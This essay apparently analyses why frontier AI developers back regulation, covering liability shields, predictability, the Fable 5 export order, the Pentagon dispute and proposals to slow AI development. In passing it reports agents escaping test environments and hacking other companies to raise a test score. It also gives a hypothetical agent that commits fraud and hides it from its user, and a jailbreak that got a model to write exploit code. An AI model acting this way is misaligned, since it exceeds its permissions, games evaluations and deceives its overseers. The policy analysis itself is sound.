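Suppose the developer in the example could remove the risk entirely with a safety programme costing $400 million a year. The programme would be worth its cost because it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But it would save the developer only $300 million in expected payments, so lawsuits alone would not persuade the developer to fund it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but cannot collect the full sum. With a $1 billion cap on liability, the developer would spend no more than $10 million to remove the risk.

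Shavell's analysis therefore supports regulating frontier developers, but not protecting them from lawsuits in return. He concluded that lawsuits and rules often work best together. He also concluded that obeying the rules should not automatically excuse a company from liability, because the company would then have no reason to take sensible precautions that the rules missed.

A developer that cared only about its own costs would oppose a rule that forced it to run the $400 million programme with no shield, because it would save only $300 million in damages and end up $100 million a year worse off. It would favour a $20 million audit requirement that came with the $1 billion cap, which would leave it $270 million better off. If limiting liability is the main motive, developers should favour cheap rules that protect them from lawsuits and resist expensive rules that don't.

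Some people would rather make lawsuits effective against companies that could not pay the full damages for a catastrophe. Weil has proposed in other work that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of harm too large for the developer to cover. The developer would then pay in advance for part of that risk. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. This would be difficult because insurers will not currently sell enough coverage.

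Mandatory insurance would also achieve little if developers were shielded from liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company has no reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring. If a law forced it to buy a policy anyway, the price would no longer reflect how dangerous its models were. Insurers would stop rewarding careful developers with lower premiums, which is much of the reason to involve insurers.

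### How regulation can reduce liability

Preemption of claims gives developers the most complete protection from liability. Congress could forbid states to impose any requirement on frontier models beyond the federal ones. Such a clause might end injury suits even without mentioning them, because a court may treat an award of damages as a state requirement. The Supreme Court read a clause on medical devices this way in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), and so barred a patient's claims over a federally approved device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a prescription drug's warning label, although federal officials had approved the label. The drug statute had no comparable clause. A developer's lawyers would therefore care a great deal about the wording of a preemption clause, which most legislators might overlook.

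The value of a compliance defence depends on how demanding the rules are. If a law required only a published safety plan and an annual audit, those two steps could protect a developer from a billion-dollar claim. Weil and Arnold argue that protection in return for such light duties would be historically unusual. It would also leave developers with little reason to take precautions the law did not expressly require. The defence looks more reasonable if regulators set detailed and demanding standards, but few officials yet know enough about frontier models to write them.

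Legislatures can also raise the standard of fault. Under a standard of gross negligence, for example, a supermarket might pay for a fall on spilled milk only if the manager had watched several customers slip and still told the staff to leave it there. This can save a developer almost as much as a cap. If victims of the $50 billion disaster had a 60% chance of proving negligence but only a 10% chance of proving gross negligence, the higher standard would cut the developer's expected payment from $180 million a year to $30 million.

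Bills that cap damages may protect a company against different claims, depending on whether the cap applies to each incident, to each victim, or only to punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. A cap per victim would help a developer that faces many lawsuits from families, while a cap per incident would help it after a single large disaster.

A company may get some protection even if the law does not address liability, because it can cite its compliance with official standards as evidence that it took reasonable care. Weil expects this to matter, since courts tend to ask narrow questions about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, rather than whether they should have bought a smaller car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, rather than whether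 it should have built such a powerful model at all. If so, an official list of practices could shape what courts regard as well established, and a developer that helped write the list would probably have little trouble following it.

However, this protection is weak. A jury may still expect more than the standard requires, as it may with the landlord's stair rail, and a company that fell short of the standard would have supplied evidence against itself.

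### The accusation that developers want to escape ordinary law

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that developers want new rules instead of the law that binds everyone else. Developers have asked for a federal agency to license large models, a bar on states enforcing their own laws, and an antitrust exemption so that competitors can coordinate. In Teachout's view, each of these measures would remove AI from the reach of ordinary law, including injury law.

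Teachout offers three explanations. First, technology investors and executives got used to special treatment under Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects internet platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Second, people who specialise in forecasting catastrophes often know little about law. Third, immunity could be worth trillions of dollars to the companies, which would also find a new regulator easier to control than the existing legal system. Only the third involves a deliberate wish to avoid paying for harm, so even on Teachout's account, some people who ask for new rules may not realise what existing law can do.

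Teachout's best point is that an industry might capture one federal agency but would struggle to win over 50 state attorneys general, thousands of private lawyers and the juries who decide their cases. If officials are likely to defer to the companies they regulate, private lawsuits become a more valuable check, and a developer that offers to accept a regulator in place of lawsuits is offering a bad trade.

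Not all the requests on Teachout's list would limit developers' liability, however. A licence does not stop an injured person from suing the company that holds it. An antitrust exemption would let developers agree to slow down together, which might harm competition but would not affect injury claims. Overriding state law could limit liability, because states make most of the law under which injured people sue. The accusation is therefore strongest against developers that want broad preemption.

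Teachout also argues that capital markets won't fund products that carry high liability, so a company that had to disclose a danger of mass destruction would fail to raise money and would not build the product. But Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same filing in which it sought to sell them shares. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they have little financial reason to distinguish a $50 billion disaster from a $1 trillion one if either would bankrupt the company. The threat of lawsuits should be much better at deterring investors from funding products that cause the harms the families in San Francisco allege, since a company could face such claims every year and would have to pay them out of its profits.

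People who disagree with Teachout about almost everything else have made a similar accusation. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks told them to stop pretending they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Sacks meant that existing law was enough, whereas Teachout wants to strengthen it and add safety laws.

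In the podcast episode *What Do AI Giants Really Want?*, Dayen and Stoller (2026) also suggest that the companies' sudden interest in federal regulation is really about liability. Their main example is the fight over Colorado's AI law, in which they say technology companies intervened at the last moment to avoid liability. One of their guests was a Colorado legislator directly involved in the fight, who had first-hand knowledge of the lobbying but was not neutral about it.

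OpenAI's response to the eight state lawsuits partly fits the accusation. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", but did not ask for immunity. The statement could mean that OpenAI would rather face a general rule than a series of lawsuits, but it could also mean that the company simply wants its competitors to follow the same rules.

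Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, more than two years before the first family sued OpenAI over a death. He could not have been reacting to such lawsuits, though he may have foreseen them, so the timing counts against the simplest version of the theory that developers favour regulation to limit their liability.

### How regulation can help plaintiffs

A transparency law can make a developer easier to sue. In a negligence case the plaintiff has to show what a careful company would have done, which is difficult if the only experts work for the defendant. If the developer has published a safety framework, the plaintiff can use the company's own description of what it should do. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to attack power grids but skips the test to meet a release date, and criminals then use the model to black out a city. The victims'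 lawyers could show the jury that the company had promised to run the test and didn't.

Incident reports help prove what a company knew. If a developer reported in March that its agent had broken into another company's computers, it could hardly claim in June that a similar break-in was unforeseeable. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, but a court can still order a developer to hand over its own copy. The annual audits in Illinois could also help plaintiffs, because an auditor might record that the company had not followed its framework. Weil and Arnold list more efficient litigation among the benefits of transparency and outside evaluation.

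The same possibility gives developers a reason to promise less. A company's lawyers will prefer a framework that commits it to "appropriate testing" over one that specifies each test, because it is hard to prove that testing was inappropriate. The threat of lawsuits may therefore make published safety plans vaguer, even as it makes developers more careful in practice.

More disclosure will not help every plaintiff. Weil describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through fraudulent emails and hides this from the user, who has not been careless. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft. There may not be one, so they might get nothing, however many documents the developer had published.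 Developers therefore have more to lose from a move to strict liability than from transparency.

The three state transparency laws contain no liability shield, so a developer that supports them may only be giving plaintiffs better evidence against it. The developer might hope that a good compliance record will impress a jury, or that Congress will later offer a shield to companies with such a record. But if it only wanted to pay less for the harm its models cause, it would have little reason to support these laws as they stand.

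## Predictable rules as a motive

OpenAI and Anthropic may have supported the Illinois law because developers want to know what the law will require of them, even if it requires a good deal. They spend billions of dollars on plans that take years to carry out, and a new rule does more damage when a plan is half finished. Protection from competitors and a wish to limit liability do not explain their support well, since the law spares start-ups and does not affect injury lawsuits.

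### What developers cannot foresee

Developers do not know which rules they will face. A data centre ordered in 2026 may still be training models in 2032. By then, Congress might have passed a light disclosure law, required a licence for every new model, or done nothing.

Developers also do not know how far the rules will differ from state to state. The three existing state laws are so similar that a developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. That would not work if two states made incompatible demands, for example if one told developers to delete users' conversations after a week and another told them to keep the conversations for a month to help investigate misuse. Countries can also make conflicting demands. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that American and Chinese rules may diverge.

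Even a developer that knows the text of every law can't be sure how officials will use their discretion. A statute that lets an official block any model posing an "unacceptable risk" might stop one model in a decade or ten in a year, depending on the official. The worst surprises of 2026 came from federal officials using existing powers, not from the differences between states that warnings about a patchwork of state laws focus on.

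### The case for one known rule

Developers have a business reason to want a single known rule because they have to commit money far in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, while it has $131 billion on hand. The rest has to come from future customers or investors. If a later rule kept its models off the market for six months, Anthropic would lose the revenue from them but would probably still owe much of the money it had committed.

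Knowing the rules in advance also helps a developer schedule its releases. If a developer knows that the law requires 30 days of government testing, it can book the testers while the model is still in training. Otherwise, it may find out on launch day and have to leave expensive servers idle for a month while its competitors catch up.

Predictable rules also matter to developers' customers. A bank that builds its fraud detection on a model wants some assurance that the model will still be available next year, which a developer can't give if an official could withdraw the model overnight. Anthropic made this argument in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model the government had forced it to withdraw. The company asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers, and said that people who defend computer systems need certainty about their access to powerful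 models.

### What certainty is worth

Economists have studied how uncertainty affects investments that a company cannot undo. Ben Bernanke argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that a company may do best to postpone even a project it expects to make money. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in a textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that invests now gives up a valuable chance to learn more first.

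Suppose a project costs a company $100. It will return $160 if the government chooses lenient rules and $70 if the government chooses strict ones, and each is equally likely. The average return is $115, so investing now gains $15 on average. But if the company waits until the government decides, it can invest if the rules are lenient and decline if they are strict. It then has an equal chance of gaining $60 or nothing, which averages $30, so it should wait if delay costs nothing.

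Waiting is worth $15 more than investing now because it avoids a 50% chance of losing $30. The size of the possible gain doesn't affect this difference. If the investment returned $260 instead of $160 under lenient rules, investing now and waiting would both be worth $50 more, and the gap would still be $15. Only the bad outcomes matter when a company decides whether to wait, which Bernanke called the bad news principle. A developer should therefore worry much more about a possible ban than about whether the mildest rules will be slightly milder.

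But delay is expensive in a fast-moving market. If rivals would take $40 of the $60 gain while the company waited, waiting would be worth only $10 on average, and the company should invest at once. Frontier developers seem to be in this position. Anthropic made its large commitments while the federal rules were unsettled, so uncertainty has evidently not stopped it from investing.

Certainty alone is worth nothing to a company that must invest now and cares only about its average profit. If the government replaced the gamble with a known rule under which the project returned $115, the company would gain $15, the same as its average gain before. It would prefer the gamble to a known rule under which the project returned $110. It would pay up to $15 to find out early whether the rules will be lenient or strict, because it could then drop the project in the strict case. But a developer can't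 tell from a transparency law what stricter law might come next.

One way predictable rules may help a developer that can't wait for them to be settled is by letting it avoid later redesign. For example, a developer that expects to need records of how it trained a model can easily keep them from the first day, but may be unable to reconstruct them a year later if it didn't.

Predictable rules can also make borrowing cheaper. Suppose the company borrowed $90 of the $100. Under strict rules the project returns $70, so the company defaults. If the default wastes $10 on lawyers and disruption, the uncertainty costs $5 on average, which lenders will pass on to the company through the interest rate. Under the known rule that returned $115, the company would always repay, so it would save that $5. The saving would be larger if lenders dislike risk.

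The company also saves money if it has fewer conflicting duties, since it can run one compliance programme and sell one version of its model. This saving is small for now because the three state laws are similar, but it would grow if other states passed laws with different demands. A developer that expects more states to act may therefore have a reason to support state laws that use the same text.

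### Vague standards and the level of care

The calculations so far assume that the company eventually learns the rule. Under negligence law, it may not learn the rule until after an accident, when a jury decides what reasonable care would have been. The legal scholar Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee found in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a vague standard can make a company take either too much care or too little.

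Vague liability rules can lead companies to take too little care or too much. A careless company may escape liability, which weakens its reason to be careful. But taking more care than necessary makes a court less likely to blame a company for an accident, so the company may spend money on precautions that do little to improve safety.

In an invented example, an accident would do $100 million of harm, and a developer can choose among three levels of testing.

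| | Basic testing | Thorough testing | Excessive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $0 | $3 million | $5 million |
| Chance of an accident | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Testing plus expected harm | $10 million | $8 million | $9 million |
| Developer's expected cost if the law clearly requires thorough testing | $10 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| The same if the standard is slightly vague | $10 million | $5.5 million | $5 million |
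| The same if the standard is very vague | $4 million | $4.5 million | $5.8 million |

Thorough testing is best for society, because testing and expected harm together cost only $8 million. If the law clearly requires thorough testing, the developer will do it, because the developer then pays for the tests but owes nothing after an accident.

In the slightly vague case, a court would certainly blame a developer that did basic testing, would have a 50% chance of blaming one that did thorough testing, and would never blame one that did excessive testing. Thorough testing now costs the developer $3 million plus half of the $5 million in expected harm, or $5.5 million in total. Excessive testing is cheaper, so the developer wastes money on it.

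In the very vague case, the court has a 40% chance of blaming the developer after basic testing, 30% after thorough testing and 20% after excessive testing. Each step up in testing lowers the chance of blame by only 10 percentage points, so the developer does the minimum. The law on frontier models is probably more like this case, because courts have decided so few claims that nobody knows what they will expect.

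On these numbers, a clear requirement of thorough testing is best for both the developer and society. It costs the developer $3 million, compared with $5 million under the slightly vague standard and $4 million under the very vague one. A purely self-interested company could therefore ask for a clear standard that is also good policy.

### The order against Fable 5

The events of June 2026 are the best evidence that developers have reason to fear official discretion. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

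Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

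The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, points out that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells rival models. Some analysts therefore doubted that Amazon was acting only out of concern for security.

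Anthropic said that the jailbreak was minor and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, complained to Roytburg that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding. Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise, but he objects that the danger seems to have caught the government by surprise and that officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes.

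Anthropic then spent two weeks negotiating. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic would no longer need an export licence. In exchange, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

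Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. It described this as building on earlier cooperation and hoped that the whole industry would adopt a common standard. No statute required these commitments and its rivals did not have to make them, so Anthropic had in effect negotiated rules for itself while its newest product was off the market.

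The direct damage was probably limited. Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A similar order against a model that thousands of businesses had relied on for a year would do much more harm.

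Other developers faced this risk too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to prepare for export controls on any frontier model by tracing every system that used one and checking which foreign employees had access. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that this way of regulating has a "chilling effect" on research, that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

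Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". One would expect this position from a company that wanted predictable rules, but also from one that feared the technology.

Part of Anthropic's complaint, though, was that the standard was too strict. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. The company wanted a test that was clear and that its models could pass. It would presumably have fought a statute that banned any model with a known jailbreak, even though such a statute would be perfectly predictable.

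None of the three state transparency laws would have prevented the order, since a state can't limit federal export controls. A developer worried about another such order would need Congress to say when officials may block a model, what evidence they must show and how quickly a court can review the decision. The Fable 5 episode is a good reason for a developer to want a federal statute, but it doesn't explain support for state laws.

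### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which early in 2026 wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

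Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm during the case (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 27 August a judge in California struck down the other, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would have been unlikely to do if it really feared sabotage.

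A month later the Washington court ruled for the government, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that a contractor which openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the statute covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. More than eight months after the designation, Anthropic had one ruling in its favour and one against it, and still didn't know whether the government could lawfully punish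 it for its contract terms.

The dispute is weaker evidence than the Fable 5 order for the claim that developers need new safety rules. It began as a disagreement between a supplier and a customer, and a law about safety plans or audits would not have settled it. It also counts against the idea that predictability matters most to Anthropic. The company could have had a quiet relationship with the Pentagon by signing the contract, but it chose an open-ended conflict, so at least on those two uses of its models it put something else first. Linthicum thought that by getting into such a battle, Anthropic did itself the most harm.

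### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus treats both conflicts as continuing risks. The company warned that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said officials might enforce rules against it but not against similar rivals, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also listed the White House's framework for checking models before release among its risks, and said export controls might return.

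Companies routinely warn investors about changes in policy, and SpaceX's prospectus contained a passage similar to Anthropic's about its relations with the government, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The larger danger is the reaction of private customers, who Anthropic warned might delay buying its products, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan. Unlike many such warnings, Anthropic's described things that had already happened. An earlier version of the prospectus cited the presidential order, the Pentagon's label and the export controls as examples, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

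According to Zhou, the prospectus also warns that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could help competitors in less regulated places to innovate and grow faster. Anthropic has therefore told investors that it could lose business because of regulation, while telling legislators that regulation is necessary. The two statements are compatible, since a company can favour a rule that costs it money, but they make it harder to argue that Anthropic expects every form of regulation to be good for its profits.

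A company that fears selective enforcement also has reason to be wary of new regulators. A statute that gave an agency wide power to approve or reject models would replace one unpredictable power with another, and an official could punish a critic by delaying a licence. The draft federal framework in the House, for instance, would give broad rule-making powers to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5. A developer that wanted predictability above all should ask for narrow powers, fixed deadlines and quick appeals. Federal preemption alone would not provide these, because it removes differences between state laws without limiting what federal officials may do.

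### When uncertainty helps a developer

Developers sometimes gain from unclear rules. Suppose a legal duty would cost a company $50 million a year, but the law is so unclear that the company can dispute it in court for three years without complying, for $10 million in legal fees. Even if the company loses, it has saved $140 million, unless the court makes it pay for the delay. An agency unsure of its powers may also settle for less than the law would allow it to demand.

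Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Bullock considers the requirement too vague to guarantee that the audits will work, and the statute does not explicitly let any agency fill in the details. New York's regulator has some power to make rules, but he doubts that a state financial-services department can supervise software companies in California very closely, for both practical and constitutional reasons. If developers cared mainly about predictability, they should want Illinois to spell out what an audit must cover, even though the vague standard spares them work and a precise list would give an auditor more to check.

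A clear rule can also be weak. In the testing example, the developer pays $3 million if the law clearly requires thorough testing. If the law clearly required only basic testing, the developer would pay nothing, and the total cost to society of testing and expected harm would return to $10 million. Both rules are equally predictable, but a company that considered only its own costs would choose the weaker one. California's framework requirement is predictable partly because it requires so little of developers.

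A developer that supports a clear but undemanding law may therefore want clarity, or may just want light requirements. Its reaction to a clear and demanding law would be better evidence of its motive. Anthropic's call for a statutory power to block unsafe releases suggests some support for such a law, but it is a statement of principle, and a company can endorse a principle and still oppose every bill that would implement it.

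## Safety and the problem of slowing down alone

Developers usually say that they want regulation because their technology is dangerous. They argue that a company that spends time and money on precautions will fall behind competitors that don't, and that the law therefore has to bind everyone. If they are right, a company can sincerely call for a slowdown while it continues to race.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors, a process developers call recursive self-improvement. He was also concerned about an accident at OpenAI. The company revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity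 test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own guess. He admits that Anthropic has had milder incidents.

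### Why carelessness wins without a rule

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to train their next model carefully, which is slow, or carelessly, which is fast. The numbers below are invented and show how well a company does commercially.

| The company's choice | Its rival's choice | Result with no rule | Result with a penalty of 3 for carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
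| Careless | Careful | 4 | 1 |
| Careful | Careless | 0 | 0 |
| Careless | Careless | 2 | −1 |

With no rule, a company that expects a careful rival gets 4 from being careless and 3 from being careful. If it expects a careless rival, it gets 2 from being careless and nothing from being careful. Each company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both are careless and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to be careful doesn't help, because each company would still gain by breaking its promise.

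With a penalty of 3, each company does better by taking care, whatever its rival does. Both take care, so each ends up with 3 instead of 2 and neither pays the penalty. Both should therefore want the rule.

The penalty works only if someone can detect carelessness. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a penalty of 3 would lower a careless company's payoff by 1.5 on average. A company that expected its rival to be careless would then get 0.5 from carelessness and nothing from care, so it would be careless too.

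Amodei thinks reputation can partly substitute for a penalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If a good reputation moved 2.5 points from a careless company to a careful rival in the example, the careful company would get 2.5 and the careless one 1.5, so being careful would be the better choice even without a law. Amodei calls such effects very strong, but he also wants legislation, so he evidently doesn't think they are strong enough.

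### What the developers offered in 2026

In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) points out that this came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are.

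On 28 July, employees of several developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

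Amodei's September essay proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei said the second step needed coordination across the industry and, for some kinds of agreement, government support.

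In his reply, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

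On 30 November both companies published new proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

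OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. But Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if they did not. The proposal therefore does not yet bind OpenAI to anything that an outsider could check.

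In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block the release or even the internal use of a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft federal bill, published in June, already included a power to block risky models, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

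Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

Neither measure slows Anthropic much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. He estimates that the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic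 is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.

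Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's plans to investors rather than the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells them that it will pace development beyond the embedded evaluators only if the whole industry does, that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. A company has reason to sound ambitious to investors and cautious to the public, so neither the prospectus nor the essays should be taken entirely at face value. But they agree on the main point, that Anthropic will not accept a large slowdown alone.

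### Permission to cooperate

Developers could try to escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument.

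In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI and so made subscriptions less valuable. They built their complaint from public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit may fail, because executives can praise each other's proposals in public without making an agreement. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

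AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of big business also objected. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum that companies can share safety information without an exemption, and that permission to collude would let them form a cartel.

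The objection is serious because the numbers in the two-company example would also apply to a cartel, if "careful" meant "charges high prices and improves its product slowly" and "careless" meant "competes hard". Each company does best by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither competes than if both do, so a penalty for competing would make them both richer. Developers have a good deal to gain from such an arrangement, because competition keeps their prices down.

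Teachout also fears that collusion would weaken liability. It could, for example, make it harder to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. An injured person's lawyer can argue that a safety test was practical by pointing to another developer that ran it, but has no such example if all the developers have agreed to skip the test.

However, developers have a reason to want an antitrust exemption soon. Congress may take years to pass a law, and if Amodei is right about the pace of progress, the dangerous period could begin within months. Congress could limit the risk of a cartel by exempting only agreements about training and safety tests, leaving prices and wages under ordinary law, and requiring officials to approve each agreement. A statute that set the pace directly would need no exemption, since each company would be obeying the law.

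A developer that wanted only safety should accept a narrow exemption or a statute, even if officials set the terms. One that insisted on a broad exemption would look more like it wanted to join a cartel. In September, Amodei proposed that the companies coordinate the limits with government support. In November, he proposed letting a government agency lengthen the waiting period, which would leave developers less control.

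### When a frightened company would slow down alone

In the example, both companies cared only about commercial success. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would also weigh the harm to everyone else, so it might be careful even without a law.

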